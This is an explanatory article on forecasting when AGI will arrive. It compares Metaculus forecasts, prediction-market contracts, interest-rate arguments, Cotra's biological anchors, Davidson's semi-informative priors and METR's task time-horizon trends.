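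The rest of the curve is more informative than the median. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the general system would arrive by October 2028 and a 75% chance that it would arrive by June 2045. A year later, those dates were March 2028, seven months earlier, and October 2036, almost nine years earlier. The forecasters had mostly stopped expecting AGI to take decades, but had become only slightly more confident that it would arrive in the next two years.

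Metaculus lets users propose "key factors" that could change the date and vote on how strongly each would affect it. In March 2026 a Chinese war with Taiwan had the most votes on the general question, with 84, followed by strong US regulation of AI companies, with 52. Other factors included funding, delays in connecting data centres to the power grid, and AI agents that can reliably carry out more than fifty steps in a row. So voters see politics and supply as at least as important as progress in research. The lists deserve some scepticism, though, because an apparent joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna was the second most popular factor on the weak question in October 2025, with 22 votes.

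Metaculus' other questions suggest that its users, like the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey, don't always reconcile their forecasts. In October 2026 they expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the first weakly general one. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system, which must be able to assemble a toy Ferrari.

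The superintelligence forecast and the November 2030 date probably rest on different ideas of what AGI is, so it would be unwise to combine them in one timeline. The mismatch could also arise because medians don't strictly add up, because only 357 people answered the superintelligence question compared with 1,900 for general AI, or because a superintelligence might lack a suitable robot. But the mismatch was larger in October 2025, when the same sum put superintelligence almost three years before the first general AI system.

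### A bet on what OpenAI will say

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a "yes" share pays $1 and costs 14 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 14%. Unlike a Metaculus user, a trader who is wrong loses money, which should discourage careless guesses.

Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) pays out on "yes" if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. The system doesn't have to pass any test of its abilities, so the price reflects how likely OpenAI is to make the announcement, not how likely it is to build an AGI. "No" would win if OpenAI built an AGI and kept quiet, and "yes" would win if it made the announcement about an ordinary chatbot.

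ClearMarket, a site that tracks betting markets, listed the odds of "Yes" on *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* at 14% in May 2026 and 12% on 3 June. The odds had hardly moved in months. The Information, a technology news site, had earlier reported odds of 11% to 15% on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi for an announcement in the following year.

Traders had exchanged only about $78,000 on the contract by June, while bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information. It also reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Insider betting is a particular risk for a contract about an announcement, because the people who will draft the announcement can know the answer beforehand. Their trades would make the price more accurate, but the traders on the other side would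 lose money.

Brockman's remark in September showed that even a rule this short can be hard to apply. As OpenAI's president, he seemed to be an official representative, but he was speaking for himself and did not plainly announce that the company had created AGI. Polymarket leaves such decisions to an outside system called UMA, where a proposed result stands unless someone disputes it. ClearMarket notes that the contract relies on several sources and has no rule for settling disagreements between them. Betting did not end immediately after the remark, and on 7 September Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still listed the odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027.

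Kalshi has tried to prevent this kind of argument. Its rules, as they appear in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, require a company to state officially and explicitly that it has achieved AGI. Words such as "AGI-like" or "AGI-level" don't count, and on a plain reading, an executive's personal opinion wouldn't either.

Kalshi's market covers any company and runs for longer. The listing on Solflare gave a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices leave a 29% chance of no announcement by the end of 2029, and only 2 of those 29 points fall in 2030. So if no company has made the announcement by the end of 2029, the chance that one will in 2030 is just 7%, compared with 19% for 2029 calculated the same way. It is hard to see why anyone would expect such a drop. Probably few traders care enough about the distant contract to correct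 its price.

### Why long bets are worth so little

Traders have good reason to neglect distant contracts. Take a share that pays $1 in 2040 if AGI has arrived by then, and suppose that everyone agrees the chance is 50%. Someone who buys it in 2026 can't use the money for 14 years. At 5% interest, a dollar in a savings account would meanwhile grow to $1.98. The share is therefore worth

0.5 × $1 ÷ 1.05¹⁴ ≈ $0.25

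An observer who took the price for a probability would report a 25% chance, half the true figure.

The price of a "yes" share need not settle at 25 cents either. A "no" share on the same question is also worth 25 cents, so a pair is worth 50 cents today. But exchanges usually collect a full dollar to create a pair, because it is certain to pay $1 eventually. If "yes" trades at 40 cents, "no" costs about 60, and both are overpriced. A well-informed trader would buy "yes" only below 25 cents and "no" only when "yes" was above 75. Between those prices, "yes" can be badly mispriced and well-informed traders still have no reason to correct it. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money they hold.

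This problem barely affects the Polymarket contract, which had only seven months left in June 2026. Someone certain that OpenAI would announce nothing could buy "no" for 88 cents and make almost 14% by the new year. The contract's 12% is therefore more trustworthy than any price for 2040, but whether OpenAI will make an announcement by the new year is a much less interesting question.

A winning bet on AGI may also be worth little to the bettor, who will have little need for the money if AGI makes everyone rich and will be unable to collect it if AGI kills everyone. A trader who takes either possibility seriously will pay less for "yes" than their probability would suggest, even if they lose no interest while their money is tied up.

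### What interest rates might reveal

Investors stake far more money on the future in the stock and bond markets than in betting markets. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported for Fortune that investors did not care about Huang's statement. They may have disbelieved him, or they may have believed it already, so that share prices reflected it before he spoke.

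In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a different measure, the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Less saving and more borrowing push the rate up, so it matters little whether investors think advanced AI will be wonderful or catastrophic, as long as they expect it soon.

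A standard formula in economics gives a sense of the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things now, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the world's yearly growth five years after AGI was 7.4%, from only 35 forecasters. If investors were certain that growth would jump to that level in 2040, they would expect it to average 4.9% over a thirty-year loan made in 2026, and the rate would be 5.9% instead of 3%. If they gave the jump a 50% chance, the rate would be roughly 4.4%. A 0.5% yearly risk of extinction would add about half a percentage point.

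Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found long-term real interest rates far too low to fit an expectation of transformative AI within about thirty years. They concluded that markets either did not expect it that soon or were wrong. Anyone who thinks markets are wrong could borrow at low rates or bet against long-term bonds. This trade avoids much of the problem with long bets, because it pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before AGI exists.

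One objection is that most investors may never have thought seriously about AGI. The few who have can't move a market as large as the one for government bonds, and they could lose a lot of money waiting for others to agree. Low interest rates would then mean that most investors ignore AGI, and wouldn't be evidence that it is far off.

Another objection concerns the link between growth and saving. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs and the profits to go to the machines' owners have a strong reason to save more and buy shares while they still earn a wage. If enough people do this, the prospect of AGI could lower interest rates. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the population as a single person whose income rises with the economy.

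Evidence from the bond market since then is also hard to reconcile with the simple version. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, an odd response to news of better AI. A rise in yields wouldn't prove that investors expect AGI either, because heavy government borrowing or a rush to finance data centres could also cause one.

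Interest rates also respond only to the last of the three stages in Ana's forecast, AGI's effects on the economy. She gives a 50% chance that AGI will exist in a laboratory by 2030, but only a 12% chance that its effects will show in the economy by 2034. If every investor agreed with her, the real rate on a ten-year loan made today would barely move.

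## Can a date be calculated from computing power or from past failures?

Two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to calculate when AGI will arrive, rather than gather opinions as surveys, forecasting platforms and markets do. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a sufficiently capable model and when someone could afford it, and arrived at roughly even odds by 2050. In 2021, her colleague Tom Davidson reasoned almost entirely from the number of years in which people had tried and failed to build AGI, which gave a probability of about 11% by 2050. Both forecasts are now out of date, though forecasters still use parts of the reasoning.

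### From a brain to a training run

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the hardware arrived in 2008, but nobody knew what program to run on it.

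Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, mainly added the cost of finding that program through training, as developers do today. She asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that, copied and used everywhere, would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, interviewed her about how she got from the brain's computing power to a date.

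She started with an estimate of the brain's computing rate by another colleague, Joe Carlsmith. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and Carlsmith counts each firing as one to ten operations in his central estimate. This gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Critics object that much computing may go on inside the nerve cells. But the brain has about a thousand synapses for every nerve cell, so each cell would have to do over a thousand times as much computing as a synapse to change the total by much.

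Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need to be ten times as large as the brain, performing 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience. Such a model could be a little less capable than a person, and therefore smaller, but she judged that its inefficiency would more than offset this. Engineers usually build less efficient things than evolution does. A camera, for instance, is bulkier than an eye and records less detail.

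A model of this size still has to learn, and the cost depends heavily on what counts as one lesson. A language model guesses the next word and finds out immediately whether it was right. A model learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it learns whether it has won. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length, and it enters the calculation like this:

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

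Suppose the model needs 10¹⁴ lessons. If each takes one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ operations. One-hour lessons raise the total to about 4 × 10³³, and year-long lessons raise it to about 3 × 10³⁷. Nobody knew which length was right, and Cotra considered this one of her largest uncertainties.

She therefore used several guesses, or "biological anchors". The table gives the medians and weights from *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

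| Anchor | What training has to match | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Lessons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, with very long lessons | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
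| Neural network, long horizon | Lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time, each with, on average, the brainpower of a nematode worm.

She chose the weights by her own judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also gave less weight to cheap routes in general, because someone would probably have tried them already. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost a million dollars to train, it would almost certainly exist. When she weighted all the anchors equally, the median hardly changed, but the chance of a transformative model within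 five or ten years changed a good deal.

### From a training run to a date

All these figures assume the methods of 2020, so the next step was to project when someone could afford them. Cotra used three trends:

- researchers would find ways to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years;
- the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold;
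- spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Together these determine the growth of what forecasters call effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how much better the methods have become. Halving a cost every two and a half years is the same as getting 1.32 times as much for one's money each year, and doubling spending every two years multiplies it by 1.41 a year. So effective compute grows by

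1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 times a year

In 2020 the most advanced language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times higher. If the computation used for training multiplies by 2.5 each year, it reaches that level in about 29 years, in 2049. Cotra's full model included every anchor, a burst of spending before 2025 and limits on each trend. It gave a similar result, with an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

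### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check because, in its simplest form, AI companies have already passed it. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second will have done

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

by the age of thirty. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 2.5 times as many to train PaLM, a language model from 2022. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at about 5 × 10²⁶. In these terms, Grok 4 had the computing of 500 people's first thirty years.

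None of the three became AGI in the sense of OpenAI's charter, so 10²⁴ operations were not enough with the methods their developers used. This may be because models learn less from each operation than a child does, or because the brain performs far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second. A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, which the 10²⁴ figure leaves out. Passing the anchor doesn't show which explanation is right or that computing is no longer an obstacle.

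Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ to be enough, so she set her lifetime anchor ten thousand times higher, at 10²⁸, mainly to allow for machines being less efficient than brains.

### Does the brain set a limit?

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks the brain comparison can't produce a date. He divides the problem into three unknowns: how much computing power will be available, how fast knowledge of AI will grow, and how much computing power AGI needs at any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but he says they know almost nothing about the third.

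Yudkowsky argues that someone who really understood minds could build one that uses fewer operations than a brain. Nerve cells rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can finish a quick task only by doing many things at once. A chip can carry out a billion steps a second one after another, which lets it do some calculations with much less computation. Brains also use about half a million times more energy per calculation than physics requires, and he sees no reason to think that the mind's software is any closer to perfect. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody forecasts AGI by estimating when computers will match that figure.

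He also found the answer suspicious because Cotra's 2020 forecast put the date at 2050, thirty years away. Under a half-joking rule that he credits to the writer Charles Platt, people always predict that AI will arrive in thirty years.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky answered that 2050 was never meant as the most likely year. He agreed that nobody will build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra describes, because he expected developers to find something cheaper. But he argued that if brute force would work, the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit, because by then someone will probably have succeeded by that route or an easier one. On Cotra's figures, developers would be able to afford almost any training run she could imagine them needing by 2060, and Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if they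 still had no transformative AI by then. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

These probabilities depend on more than computing power. Karnofsky accepts that companies might have enough chips but still lack suitable training data, or a way to give a model millions of attempts at a task such as running a laboratory. Cotra thought her own results were probably too high for the next few years, when obstacles other than computing power would matter most, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would have had time to find a different approach.

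The disagreement is about whether brute force would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes his guess that a GPT model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If he was right, there is no upper limit, because no amount of computing would be enough. Events since then favour Karnofsky on this point, as companies have kept getting more capable models from larger training runs. But companies have also changed their training methods, notably by teaching models to reason at length before answering, so nobody has tested brute force alone.

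Even if the limit holds, it is a reason to doubt forecasts that AGI is a century away, but not forecasts that it is three years away. Karnofsky himself says that the anchors give people who expect AI soon for unrelated reasons no reason to change their minds.

### What Cotra got wrong

By 2026, forecasters had enough data to check Cotra's inputs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions of Cotra and of Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model to include AI that helps with AI research. The post gives all the growth rates below except the expected 2.8, which follows from the other two in its column.

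| Growth per year | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The expected 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 in the calculation above, which used only the slower growth that Cotra assumed after 2025.)

She and Davidson were nearly right about spending and hardware prices, though few people in 2020 foresaw companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. They missed that companies would also lengthen training runs, but about three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, comes from misjudging the efficiency of algorithms.

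Cotra had taken that input mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computing to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The computing needed had halved every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this factor to 1.3, reasoning that researchers had been working directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet work directly on a transformative model. But progress at the frontier was faster than in the study. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is higher on difficult ones, where researchers have more left to improve. Cotra therefore started with a rate that was too low for her purpose, and she should have raised it instead of lowering it.

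She had warned readers about this input, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the same weakness at the time, but his main complaint was that the whole model relied on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing. That reliance has not been a problem so far, but he was right that a report of over 200 pages could depend on one or two numbers.

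A mistake like this changes the forecast date so much because growth compounds. If effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, it would take about 21 years to rise from GPT-3's level to the medium-horizon anchor, reaching it in 2041. At a factor of 10.7, it would take 11 years, reaching it in 2031. Crox got a similar result when he put the new figures into Davidson's extended model, whose median moved from 2043 to 2030.

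The new figures also change how today's models compare with Cotra's anchors, which assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, an operation in 2025 was worth 3⁵ = 243 operations in 2020. Grok 4's training run was then equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations in 2020, which is more than even Cotra's higher lifetime anchor but only about a thousandth of the short-horizon one.

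Fixing two inputs to the old model moves its date to 2030, in line with what well-informed people now expect. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats this as good news for forecasting, which seems too generous. Agreement with current opinion doesn't show that the model is right, and many of the people who hold that opinion learned to think about AI progress from Cotra. Until AGI arrives by some agreed test, nobody can tell whether 3 × 10³⁴ was a good guess or whether an error in the anchors happens to offset another error elsewhere.

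Still, other forecasters would not necessarily have chosen better inputs. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted, among other things, hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Rose Hadshar and the Institute then put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, which gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and were more cautious, but by 2023 some of their answers already conflicted with Epoch AI's estimates.

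In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought, and that her model understated the uncertainty by using single fixed values for trends that nobody knew precisely. His version of the model gave a median of 2036. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 that August, because she had become more confident that scaling up existing methods would work and had lowered her estimate of how capable a model must be to count as transformative.

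### Scaling laws instead of brains

In 2023, Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a forecasting method that doesn't involve comparisons with the brain. It starts from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how much better a language model will get at guessing the next word as its developers add computing power. Some error always remains, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As the model's error approaches that minimum, a judge needs to read more text to tell its writing from a person's. Suppose the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, which takes 4.6 units of evidence on a natural-logarithm scale. If each word supplies 0.01 units, the judge needs 460 words. If better training cuts this to 0.0001, the judge needs 46,000. Researchers can then use the scaling law to estimate how much computing power would make a model indistinguishable from human writers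 over a given length, such as that of a scientific paper.

The key assumption is that a model able to imitate scientists at that length could also do their work. This is doubtful, because a convincing paper can describe an experiment that never took place. The scaling law also has to hold for training runs far larger than those researchers used to fit it. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024) groups the Direct Approach with Cotra's model because both assume that adding computing power, data and size will keep producing more capable models. Like Cotra's anchors, the result works best as an upper limit, since AI might transform the economy without imitating people so closely.

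### Counting the failures

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates the probability of AGI in the coming years without a theory of how AI works. It calculates the probability someone should give if they knew only when people began trying to build AGI, how much effort they have made since, and that they haven't succeeded.

A classic answer to problems of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 2). With no attempts yet made, the chance is therefore 1/2. That may be reasonable for a coin that nobody has examined, but it would have meant that AGI was as likely as not in the first year of AI research. Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a first-trial probability, p, that he could choose:

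chance of success in the next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

He counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, so there had been 64 failed years by 2020. With p = 1/300, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, or about 0.3%. Each further failure lowers it slightly. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 96%

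which leaves about 4% for success.

The choice of p has a large effect. Davidson looked at other technologies that serious researchers were trying to build, and at inventions that had transformed work and society. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report gives a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and says that a value below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify. Applying the formula to these values gives the following results:

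| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 0.9% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Laplace's rule gives the highest chance here, but it can also lead to extreme pessimism. *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post about his work, describes someone who starts out 80% confident in Laplace's rule and 20% confident that AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule made early success so likely that 64 years of failure count heavily against the rule. By 2020 this person should be over 90% sure AGI is impossible and give it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who had expected a long search would have no reason to change their mind so much.

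### What counts as a try?

The formula treats 1960 and 2020 as equal attempts, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. One alternative is to count a fixed amount of research as one trial. Suppose, for illustration, that the field had completed 64 such trials by 2020 and that it does as much research again by 2036, because it has grown so much. There are then 64 more trials instead of 16, and with p still at 1/300 the chance of success rises to

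64 ÷ (363 + 64) ≈ 15%

In practice, forecasters would also have to reconsider p, because a fixed amount of research may be more or less likely to succeed than an average year of research.

Trials can also be measured by computing, with each doubling counted as one trial. This gives more weight to periods of rapid growth than counting calendar years does. Adding up raw operations doesn't work well. If the largest training runs grow 3.6 times a year, each year's run uses more computing than those of all earlier years combined, so the long record of failure would have almost no effect on the forecast.

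Davidson combined all three ways of defining a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* gives his central estimate as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, twice the calendar-year figure. Other choices he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors"* called the approach useless because there was never a distinct "first trial" of AGI whose probability anyone could estimate. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of independent attempts, but argues that the formula gives results close to those from other reasonable starting assumptions. A more serious weakness is that the method barely responds to events. The calendar version adds six failures between 2020 and 2026, which lowers the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370. In the same period AI went from GPT-3, which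 often became incoherent over a long passage, to models that prove new theorems, and a forecaster who ignores that progress ignores most of the available evidence.

Davidson left such evidence out so that others could add it afterwards. His result is most useful for correcting two common mistakes. Even with nothing else to go on, 64 failures are compatible with an 8% chance of AGI over the following 16 years, so the long record of failure doesn't show that AGI must be remote, as some people argue. And for someone who starts from 8%, a single impressive product would have to be very strong evidence to justify the near certainty some people feel that AGI will arrive within a few years.

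### What forecasters still use

In a later review, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted several forecasting models. The staff gave the biological anchors half of the weight and Davidson's priors 28%. The combined forecast was a 27% chance by 2050, which mostly reflects how the staff divided their trust between these two very different methods.

Few forecasters would use either date today. The main things they have kept from Cotra are effective compute, which puts better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms on one scale, and the habit of asking which input would change the answer most. Comparisons with the brain have become less important because developers can now study trained models directly. Forecasters still use Davidson's priors as a starting point, a modest probability that they raise or lower as they learn more about the technology.

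Cotra's horizon length, the length of the tasks a transformative model would need to learn from, has changed the most. In 2020 she had to guess whether it would be seconds, days or years, and her guesses spanned a factor of a billion. Researchers now give models tasks of different lengths and record which ones they can finish.

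## What do trends in measured performance imply?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The longest horizon rose from under four minutes in early 2023 to at least 16 hours in early 2026. If horizons kept growing at any of the rates METR has measured, models would complete month-long software tasks half the time by early 2028. To predict a date for AGI from this trend, a forecaster must also decide which horizon counts as AGI and assume that METR's tasks resemble ordinary work.

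### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes, and a third, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

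The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, and measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. This gives unusually slow people less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or failure.

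Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever β is. A model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one.

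The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

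### From minutes to hours

The first five figures in the table come from METR (2026), which tested models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
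| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut some of them by 20%. The last two rows use the corrected method, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others, and the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably larger than the table shows.

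METR finds the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates and fitting a straight line. In its January 2026 results, horizons doubled every 196 days if the line starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Later in 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both gave doubling times of about four months. The differences are large, because a horizon that doubles every 196 days is multiplied by about 3.6 in a year, whereas one that doubles every 89 days is multiplied by about 17.

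The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year because progress was uneven. METR gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out those flat months. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimates for GPT-4 fell and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

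There is another reason to doubt the 89-day rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty for models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes in 2024, so the 89-day rate includes some of these easy doublings.

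The seven-month rate has the opposite weakness, because it depends partly on GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds. Four months seems the most sensible single figure, though it could change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January results, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been devoting a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and that share can't rise indefinitely.

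### When would models manage a month's work?

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, a model needs

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

to reach it. That takes about 10 months at 89 days per doubling, 14 months at four months, or 24 months at seven months. Counting from March 2026, the dates are January 2027, May 2027 and March 2028.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for the same milestone was mid-2029, based on a starting horizon of under two hours and the slower rate. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, was also too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecast already looked too low, though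 she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

These calculations assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a fixed date. An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off is harder to rule out, because its early part looks exponential. METR sees no sign of a slowdown so far, and without one the data can't show where a ceiling might be.

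### Which horizon would be AGI?

Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because of a proposal by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He defined a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working time for the task. He thought such a system would surpass people at writing large software applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long many new employees take to become useful.

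The data give no reason to choose a month over a year or a whole career. The table applies the three growth rates to each choice, again starting from 16 hours in March 2026.

| Horizon taken as AGI | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
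| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | March 2029 | April 2030 | May 2033 |

A career is almost 500 times as long as a month, but requiring a career-long horizon instead of a month-long one delays the forecast date by only two years at the fastest growth rate and five at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues note that AGI could also have an infinite horizon, if it can complete a task of any length. The trend can't give a date for AGI defined that way, because exponential growth never reaches infinity.

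All the dates in the table are for software and closely related work, whereas AGI has to cover most intellectual work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its graphical interface. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field is a hundredth of the one in software, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years at four months per doubling.

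### Reliability and long tasks

An employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time. METR's time horizons are four to six times shorter when it requires 80% success instead of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That horizon would have to double 5.7 times to reach a month, which moves the three dates to August 2027, February 2028 and July 2029.

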